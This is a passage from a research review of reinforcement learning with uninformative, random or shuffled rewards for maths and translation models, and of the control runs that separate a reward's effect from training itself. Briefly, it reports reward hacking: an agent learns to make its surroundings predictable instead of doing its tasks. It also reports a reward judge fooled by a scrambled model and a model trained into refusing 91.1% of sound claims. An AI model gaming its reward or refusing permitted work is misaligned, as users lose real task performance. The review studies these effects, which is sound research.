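Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because no probability can exceed 1. Shao and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, so clipping never pushes it down, but clipping pushes it up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross either. Each new batch of solutions resets the limits around the current probabilities. Over many batches, a likely token can therefore keep increases that happen by chance, while clipping counters its large decreases. Likely behaviour should become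 more common as a result, even though the reward does not favour it.

Reinforcing a model's likely behaviour would help only if that behaviour is also its better behaviour. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions. It could not run the code and made up the output, but 60.9% of these solutions were correct, compared with only 28.0% of the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its solutions contained code.

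Shao and colleagues tested how much this habit mattered without training, by making each solution begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math rose by 15.0 points, about 70% of its gain from random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. A change of style could therefore account for much of the improvement in Qwen2.5-Math and explain why other models did not share it.

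The evidence that clipping caused the change of style is weaker. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways and found no reliable gain from random rewards in any of them. But two of the three also cut the number of updates to an eighth, so the model had less chance to change. The third removed only the clipping rule, and some of those runs still improved greatly.

### Other algorithms, and a test of clipping

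Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, also attributed the effect of random rewards to the algorithm. They trained the same model with random rewards using four methods. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other samples as its baseline, and with REBEL, which fits the model to differences in reward between pairs of solutions. Accuracy changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older method that also uses clipping. But GRPO did not reliably improve accuracy, which rose with one random seed and fell with another.

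They also tried GRPO and REINFORCE on a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE showed no such tendency. This supports the idea that GRPO favours what a model already tends to do, though either clipping or the division by the spread of rewards could be the cause.

Chen and colleagues then tested clipping directly and found nearly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported. They copied most of the original settings but told the model to put its final answer in a box. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

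They also calculated that the ordinary part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is less decisive than it sounds, because the ordinary part has a random sign and mostly cancels over time. A correction 17 times smaller but always in the same direction would match its cumulative effect after about 300 updates. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

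In the same experiments, greater certainty was neither necessary for a gain in accuracy nor enough to produce one. Entropy (which is lower when the model is more certain) fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds. In another run, on harder training problems, the model became more certain but settled on a worse solution. Kiegeland and Kreutzer had reached a similar conclusion about peakiness in translation from much less direct evidence.

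Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards do less harm to stronger models. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ solutions in a group are correct. They measure the learning signal in favour of correct solutions that random rewards destroy, which on average is

$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 solutions, the amount lost is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a model that is usually right loses less. But the amount is also 1.75 if only 2 are correct, and it always equals the whole signal that correct rewards would have supplied. This may explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why their accuracy rises.

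Their experiments show gains outside the Qwen-Math family. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller relative of the original model, did not gain as much.

### Memorised test questions

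Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's training data contained the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the questions correctly from the partial text. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no questions exactly and answered 2% correctly.

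This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's pretraining data. To test whether memorisation caused the gains, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which mostly disappeared on the 10-step problems.

However, the comparison varies more than contamination. The new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, which require different skills from competition problems. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, while the random one was 0 or 1. Random rewards might have failed on these problems even if MATH-500 had been clean.

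Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 questions became more probable under the model while the full text became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less probable. They could strengthen or weaken Qwen's performance on the contaminated questions by adjusting particular neurons in its middle layers.

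That fits the idea that training made memorised answers easier to retrieve. But they also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had, so even on their account memorisation does not explain all the gains.

Chen and colleagues' improved Llama model does not settle whether contamination explains the gains, because they report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both its base model and its teacher. Tasks that the models are unlikely to have memorised provide better evidence against that explanation.

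### A low starting score

Other critics argued that several papers on weak or random rewards had understated how good their models were before training. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts, and their own measurements give this argument some support.

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy before training |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default, used in the main experiments | 49.4% |
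| A short label saying that a maths problem follows | 55.8% |
| A prompt from an evaluation study | 61.6% |
| A prompt from another reinforcement learning study | 63.2% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% |

Random rewards brought the model to about 70.8%, only two points more than the placeholder text did. Similarly, when Wu, Zhang and colleagues removed the chat template, the fixed wording that marks who is speaking, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one. They therefore think most of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template.

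Google's translation system had a similar problem in 2016, when a better decoder reduced the gain from reinforcement learning by about half. In both cases, training partly made up for a poor choice of settings. But a low starting score does not explain why random updates improved Qwen's behaviour rather than making it worse.

### Models already suited to the task

Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has memorised the test. They measured how good a model was with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. One of their tests, Operation, consists of problems that define new mathematical operations. Neither model could complete the questions when given only the first part, which suggests that they had not memorised the test.

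| Model and test | Exact completions from 60% of the question | Accuracy before | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 21.2% | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 0% | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 0% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |

Random rewards therefore improved both models on a test that neither seems to have memorised. The gains may partly come from formatting. Rewarding only the format raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on Operation by 10.0 points and Llama's by 8.4, and Llama gained only slightly more from random rewards.

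Starting accuracy would have predicted these results poorly. Qwen2.5-7B began at 45.2% on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and random rewards lowered it to 32.7%. On Operation it began much lower and gained 26.4 points. Pass@k may be a better predictor because it detects good solutions that the model produces only occasionally, which training can reinforce. But it did not predict every case, since Qwen2.5-7B also rose from 1.5% to 10.2% on logic puzzles for which Wu, Wang and colleagues considered it poorly suited.

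### Random rewards at different stages of pretraining

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the starting model by using versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. They evaluated the model on newly generated arithmetic word problems, which it could not have memorised.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. After 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised average accuracy by 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3 points. The developers then switched to a more selective mixture of text. After another 5 billion tokens, the model's starting accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards added 26.8 points on average.

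That average came mostly from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect also varied across twelve versions from this last stage, where the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. Random rewards can evidently produce large gains without memorised questions, but they do not do so reliably.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many of the sampled solutions are correct. They trained the last model from before the change of text and the first from after it on identical solutions with identical random rewards. On average, the earlier model gained 0.6 points when trained on its own solutions and 2.9 when trained on the later model's. The later model gained 4.5 points from the earlier model's solutions and 13.7 from its own. The gains therefore depended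 on both the quality of the solutions and something about the model being trained.

The researchers also replaced the training questions with random tokens. With an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The model cannot have learned to solve nonsense questions, so training must have changed something more general, perhaps how it lays out its answers. The 68.5% overstates what random rewards achieve on their own, because identifying the best run requires knowing the correct answers.

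*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward programs, does not settle whether clipping, contamination or the strength of the model explains the gains, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Clipping seems the weakest general explanation of the three, since Chen and colleagues saw gains without it. Nevertheless, Shao and colleagues gave it more prominence in the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* than in the preprint, which left the exact mechanism to future work. Memorisation probably enlarged the original gain on MATH-500, but it cannot explain gains on newly generated problems.

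### Comparison with translation

| | Translation: Choshen and colleagues | Mathematics: Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | REINFORCE without a baseline | GRPO with clipping |
| Uninformative reward | 1 for every output | 0 or 1 at random |
| Gain from uninformative reward | 0.41 BLEU | 21.4 percentage points |
| Gain from informative reward | 0.42 BLEU | 29.1 percentage points |
| Evidence of memorised test questions | None reported | Strong |

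Both experiments started with a model that already produced many good outputs, which seems to matter in both fields. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward failed on an unfamiliar kind of text, where their model's first choices were often wrong, just as random rewards failed for Llama on MATH-500. The late-pretraining OLMo model also resembles their cross-domain model in that both learned a great deal from a correct reward and very little from an uninformative one.

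The gains in translation and mathematics came from different kinds of update. The 2019 version of REINFORCE had no clipping, so clipping cannot explain the gain in translation. The constant push that reinforced every sampled translation cannot explain the gain in mathematics, because GRPO removes it. RLOO, the method closest to the one used for translation, brought no gain with random rewards. If the two gains share a cause, it is probably more general, such as noisy updates that sometimes strengthen a useful behavior.

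Shao and colleagues also used a different stopping rule from Choshen and colleagues. They report accuracy at the end of training, smoothed over several steps, so they could not benefit from choosing a version of the model that scored well by chance, as Choshen and colleagues could.

Both models became more certain, at least in some runs. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Choshen and colleagues showed this effect for their constant reward only in a simulation. In later runs, entropy and accuracy rose together, which makes it harder to treat certainty as the common cause.

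The difference in size is easier to understand. A mathematical solution can depend on one early choice, such as whether to write code, and the final answer is either right or wrong. A small change in the probability of that choice can affect hundreds of later tokens. BLEU adds up many separate word choices, and no single change in habit is likely to improve most of them at once. One exception might be correcting a habit of stopping too early, which makes translations too short.

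Researchers who train language models to solve mathematics have made little use of the translation work. Shao and colleagues cite Choshen and colleagues once, in a list of studies suggesting that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, but do not compare the two experiments or cite Kiegeland and Kreutzer. Wu, Zhang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues cite neither translation paper. None of these groups' main experiments gives a language model a constant reward under REINFORCE without a baseline, so they do not show whether the 2019 control would also have raised Qwen's accuracy.

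## Controls that separate the effect of a reward from the effect of training

Most reinforcement learning papers report how much a model's score rose during training. That increase combines what the model learned from the reward with everything else that training changed. To separate the two, researchers need a second run that is identical except that its reward is uninformative.

Suppose a model scores $S_0$ before training, $S_r$ after training with the real reward, and $S_u$ after identical training with an uninformative one. The usual figure then splits into two parts:

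$$S_r - S_0 = (S_r - S_u) + (S_u - S_0)$$

The reward's effect is $S_r - S_u$. The rest of the gain, $S_u - S_0$, is the effect of training itself, which includes exposure to new text and sharper probabilities.

| Experiment (BLEU) | After minus before | Gain from constant reward | Reward's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choshen and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer, cross-domain | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 |

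The usual figure overstated the reward's effect by 0.41 points in 2019 but apparently did not overstate it in 2021. The 2021 estimate is rough, because the three runs with the BLEU reward had a standard deviation of 0.56, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 3.7.

### Constant, random and shuffled rewards

A constant reward is a usable control for REINFORCE without a baseline. With GRPO or minimum risk training, it simply returns the starting model.

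A control that replaces the reward with a constant should set that constant to the average real reward. Choshen and colleagues used 1, although most translations score well below that, so their control produced larger gradients than the BLEU reward did. Adam would have cancelled most of this difference, but a simpler optimiser would not.

With GRPO, researchers can use random rewards instead. In *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) used them as a control for translation from English. Their real reward, which requires no human reference, was a translation's average BLEURT similarity to the other translations sampled for the same sentence. They drew the random rewards from a normal distribution and scored the results with COMET, which they did not use in training.

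| Model and target language | Before | Random reward | Real reward | Reward's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Japanese | 0.530 | 0.516 | 0.759 | 0.243 |
| Llama, Chinese | 0.667 | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.003 |
| Llama, German | 0.696 | 0.692 | 0.724 | 0.032 |
| Mistral, Japanese | 0.567 | 0.584 | 0.704 | 0.120 |
| Mistral, Chinese | 0.576 | 0.677 | 0.708 | 0.031 |
| Mistral, German | 0.657 | 0.641 | 0.693 | 0.052 |
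| Average | 0.616 | 0.638 | 0.719 | 0.08 |

On average, random rewards account for about a fifth of the improvement, but for Chinese they account for 95% of Llama's gain and 77% of Mistral's. When Ichihara and colleagues rewarded similarity to human references instead, Llama reached 0.802 in Chinese, so a more informative reward could still help there. They don't report how much the translation results varied between runs, and the smallest effects in the table may be due to chance.

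Training with random rewards can also make a model worse. In news summarisation, it lowered Llama's score for overlap with human summaries from 0.362 to 0.329, while training with the real reward raised it to 0.410. The usual figure, the gain over the original model, is 0.048, which is smaller than the reward's effect of 0.081, measured against random rewards. But someone deciding whether to train the model at all needs the 0.048 figure, because the alternative is to keep the original model.

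A random reward may also change the model on examples where the real reward would not. If all eight answers to an easy mathematics problem are correct, GRPO makes no update from them, but random rewards would still differ and cause one. Randomly shuffling the real scores within each group of outputs avoids this, because equal scores stay equal.

Shuffling rewards among translations of the same sentence removes information about which translation is better but keeps information about how hard the sentence is. Shuffling rewards across a batch removes both, and it is the only option when the model produces one translation per sentence.

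Shuffling rewards without restriction does not bias the control, even though some outputs get their own score back by chance. Preventing these matches would introduce a bias, because an output whose reward is $d$ above the average of its group of $G$ would receive, on average, a reward $d/(G-1)$ below that average. With two outputs, the rewards would always swap, and the control would train the model to prefer the worse translation.

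*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) applies a similar idea to supervised labels. Besides a plain shuffle, it uses a control that changes exactly half the labels while matching example difficulty and label frequency. The prompts, their order and the number of updates stay the same.

A scrambled control can still teach the model something harmful. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a language model to refuse to act on analyses whose evidence did not support their claims. Correct refusals rose from 25% to 100%. In the control, which mismatched claims and answers, correct refusals fell to 5%, and the model wrongly refused 91.1% of sound claims. Yin had predicted that the control would stay within 10 points of the starting model. Subtracting the control's score from the trained model's gives an effect of 95 points,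 although the trained model improved by only 75 points over the starting model. Supervised training alone reached 100%, so the experiment cannot show what reinforcement learning added.

### Rewards copied from a twin run

Shuffling keeps the rewards from each batch, but those rewards depend on the control model's own outputs and may fall as that model gets worse. A yoked control instead starts with two identical copies of a model. The first is rewarded for its own outputs, and the second receives the same rewards in the same order, whatever it produces.

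The design comes from animal experiments in which one dog could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same shocks and could not stop them. The psychologist Russell Church objected in 1964 that individual differences between the animals could bias the comparison, a problem that using identical copies of a model avoids.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) used this design with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In each game, the model answered A or B twice. For one copy, "B, then A" earned a reward 90% of the time and any other sequence 10% of the time. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards as the first, regardless of its own answers. After 64 updates, both copies learned a new game with different answer tokens.

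The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned the new game faster. Averaged over the test, their expected reward rose by 3.24 percentage points more than that of their yoked counterparts, with a 95% interval of 2.38 to 4.09. The difference was positive for all eight starting models.

This figure measures how quickly the models learned a later task. The reward had a much larger effect on the task that earned it. In an earlier set of eight pairs, the copies with informative rewards gave the rewarded sequence in 99% of games, and the yoked copies gave it in 15%. A small penalty for answering B first also steered the yoked copies away from it.

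Other copies did no reward learning during the first game. Compared with these, the copies with informative rewards gained 3.81 points more, and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (interval −0.22 to 1.50). The advantage over the yoked copies therefore arose mostly because informative rewards helped, and hardly at all because uninformative ones did damage.

A yoked control does not show how the reward helped, because the twins had practised different answers. Supervised training on the successful copies' answers, without their rewards, reproduced 3.35 of the 3.81 points. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on identical answers written in advance. In each set of eight answers, one copy received its two rewards after "B, then A", while the other received two rewards at random. The copy with informative rewards learned a later task faster in all 16 pairs,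 by 8.67 points on average. This number is not comparable with 3.24 because the test was different.

Fixing the answers isolates only part of a reward's effect, because in translation a reward also changes which words the model goes on to sample and practise. The ordinary yoked design, in which a translation model would receive the BLEU score that its twin had earned for the same sentence, includes that effect. The twins would need different random seeds, because otherwise they would start by sampling the same translations and the copied scores would be correct.

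### A placebo for an added signal

Researchers often add a second training signal to the main reward. They can test whether the signal's content matters by comparing it with a placebo. Wang (2026) did this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, using language models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Every model was trained with GRPO and rewarded for completing the task. The added signal concerned predictions of what the model would observe next.

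Wang provided the signal in two ways, as an extra reward for accurate predictions and as a supervised loss on the correct prediction. As placebos for the supervised loss, Wang replaced the correct text with predictions from other contexts, strings of unrelated vocabulary, or bare random words. The table shows a four-billion-parameter model's success rates on 140 games.

| Training | Runs | Success |
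|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3 | 44.1% on average |
| Task reward, with each batch used twice | 1 | 48.6% |
| Task reward and correct predictions | 3 | 59.5% on average |
| Task reward and predictions from other contexts | 2 | 81.4%, 67.9% |
| Task reward and unrelated vocabulary | 1 | 87.1% |
| Task reward and random words | 1 | 67.9% |

Training on correct predictions added 15.4 points, but training on meaningless targets, which were predictions from other contexts, did at least as well. With the same two random seeds, correct predictions reached 68.6% and 57.9%, and predictions from other contexts reached 81.4% and 67.9%. The 15.4-point gain therefore doesn't show that learning to predict the environment helps. Wang attributes the gain to the supervised update itself, which seems to steady training whatever the target.

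With the signal as an extra reward, success fell to 0.7%, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards and so magnified small differences in prediction accuracy. The model learned to make its surroundings predictable instead of doing its tasks. When Wang removed that division, the model reached 52.9% success with the signal and 57.9% without it.

Another control replaced the prediction reward with noise of the same variance. The scores recorded during training were 49.5% with the task reward alone, 23.4% with the noise and 1.0% with the prediction reward. Noise therefore accounts for about half the drop in score, and the content of the prediction reward accounts for the rest.

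All these runs included the reward for completing the task, so the study does not test whether that reward mattered. Most of the placebos also had only one or two runs on the 140-game test.

### Training and decoding without a reward

Training a model on its own samples, without a reward, shows how much it gains from training alone, and the gain can be large. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and fine-tuned the model on those solutions without checking whether they were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on a test of newer problems, and the other five models in the study also improved.

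The result of this control depends on the sampling settings, so they should match those of the reinforcement learning run. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and excluded unlikely tokens, so fine-tuning taught the model to avoid those tokens. If they had sampled from the model's exact probabilities, the average update would have started at zero, as with a constant reward. The control may also make the model worse, as *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found can happen when training on unfiltered samples.

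Researchers can test whether greater certainty explains a gain by comparing the trained and starting models at equal entropy. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes this comparison on competition mathematics. At a temperature of 0.6, the trained model had an entropy of 0.22 and the starting model about 0.47. Raising the trained model's temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy to 0.47. If the trained model still does better at equal entropy, its lower average entropy cannot fully explain the gain.

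Training can sharpen a model's output distribution unevenly, which no temperature setting can reproduce. The best temperature Zhang and colleagues found for their starting model gave 43.5%, compared with 55.3% after training without a reward. So even a gain that temperature cannot reproduce may not come from a reward at all.

Sharpening whole answers is also different from sharpening each token. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trains models to favour the complete answers to which they already assign the highest probability. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 by up to 23.0 points at the same temperature. It also added 4.4 points to a model that had already been trained on rewards for correct answers, although lowering that model's temperature, which sharpens each token, had no effect.

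*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) gives some evidence that training on rewards and training for certainty affect models differently. Over 16 random seeds, models trained only to become more certain did worse as the decoding temperature rose, while models trained with reinforcement learning often did better.

The starting model should also get its best prompt and decoding settings. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses a slower sampling method that favours answers that are probable as a whole, and it nearly matches GRPO on the kind of problems GRPO was trained on. This suggests that the starting model could already produce the better answers, though GRPO may still have needed the reward to make them common in ordinary sampling.

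The advantage of better sampling also depends on how hard the problems are. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that the same sampling method and beam search both helped on easier mathematics problems. On harder competition problems, both did worse than ordinary sampling, while training with a reward for correct answers clearly improved results.

### Other metrics, unseen tests and repeated runs

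A metric outside the reward can show whether a gain extends beyond the rewarded score. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using BLEU as the reward did not produce the largest gain in COMET. Yin found a more serious failure, in which the automatic judge that supplied the reward rated 56.2% of the scrambled control's answers correct, while separate model-based raters, which were not told which model had written each answer, accepted 5.0%.

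Researchers need to apply the outside metric to the control run too, since random rewards also raised COMET for Llama's Chinese translations.

Testing on unseen data helps rule out gains that come from memorised answers or from habits that suit only the training examples. *Omnilingual MT* reports that reinforcement learning on instructions written from a few templates improved scores on similar data but generalised poorly. In ALFWorld, the gain from supervised predictions fell from 15.4 points to 7.9 in unfamiliar settings. Training without an informative reward could also produce some of these gains, so an unseen test still needs a control run.

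Several model families are necessary because the effect of training with an uninformative reward varies so much between them, as random rewards in mathematics showed. Repeated runs matter because results can also vary between runs of the same model. When Wang trained an eight-billion-parameter model on correct predictions, two of three runs fell to zero and the other reached 85.0%.

Detecting a small difference between rewards takes many training runs. If BLEU varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a study needs about 17 runs with each reward for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 points, and about six with each for a difference of 0.2 points.

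### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

A control run may fail only because its settings suit the real reward. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward gained 0.09 points at a lower learning rate. Subtracting this gain reduces the real reward's effect from 2.27 to 2.18 points, which hardly matters here, but a correction of that size could matter a lot when the whole gain is half a point.

Using the same settings for both runs isolates the effect of changing the reward. Tuning each run separately tests whether training with an uninformative reward could have done as well under better settings. Both comparisons are useful, but the second is fair only if researchers try the same number of settings for each run. Separate tuning also gives the control some information about quality, because researchers choose its settings by BLEU on development data.

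Keeping the best checkpoint has the same problem and also hides harm. Mittal and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers and another with a reward for answers to which the starting model assigned high probability. The second reward tests for sharpening, since it contains no information about correctness.

| Reward | MATH-500, early-stopped checkpoint | MATH-500, last checkpoint |
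|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Answers probable under the starting model | 63.5% | 19.6% |

The model rewarded for correct answers beat the sharpened model by 3.3 points at the early-stopped checkpoints and by 47.3 points at the final ones. The sharpened model collapsed because short answers tend to have higher total probability. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the answer length and ignored the end-of-text token, the sharpened model still scored 60.0% at the end of training.

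The right checkpoint to compare depends on whether accuracy can be monitored during training. Someone who can monitor it would stop the sharpened run early, so for them the practical advantage is 3.3 points. Someone without correct answers to check against might not know when to stop. Reporting both scores, with the last checkpoint taken at a step fixed in advance, would show how much a control's success depended on the choice of checkpoint.

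### Controls in the main translation studies

Only three of these translation studies report a comparison with an uninformative reward in their main experiments. Several others included controls that ruled out narrower explanations, but without that comparison the reward's effect remains unknown. Effects are in BLEU points unless the table gives another metric. The 2019 and 2021 effects are for REINFORCE without a baseline.

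| Study | Uninformative reward | Other controls | Reward's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | None | Training partly on the model's own words, without a reward | Unknown |
| Shen and colleagues | None | Three different rewards; human evaluators | Unknown |
| Wu, Schuster and colleagues | None | Better decoding for the starting model; human ratings | Unknown |
| Edunov and colleagues | None | Better decoding for the starting model; repeated runs | Unknown |
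| Wu, Tian and colleagues | None | Supervised training on added machine translations; repeated runs | Unknown |
| Choshen and colleagues | Constant | Several other rewards; several pretrained models | 0.01 |
| Wieting and colleagues | None | Two different rewards; human ratings | Unknown |
| Kiegeland and Kreutzer | Constant | Self-training; several training temperatures; three runs | 0.11 in-domain, 2.27 cross-domain |
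| Donato and colleagues | None | Six different rewards | Unknown |
| Yehudai and colleagues | None | A metric of meaning; professional translators | Unknown |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | None in main experiments | Metrics outside the reward; human comparisons | Unknown |
| Ichihara and colleagues | Random | A metric outside the reward; two language models | 0.08 COMET on average |
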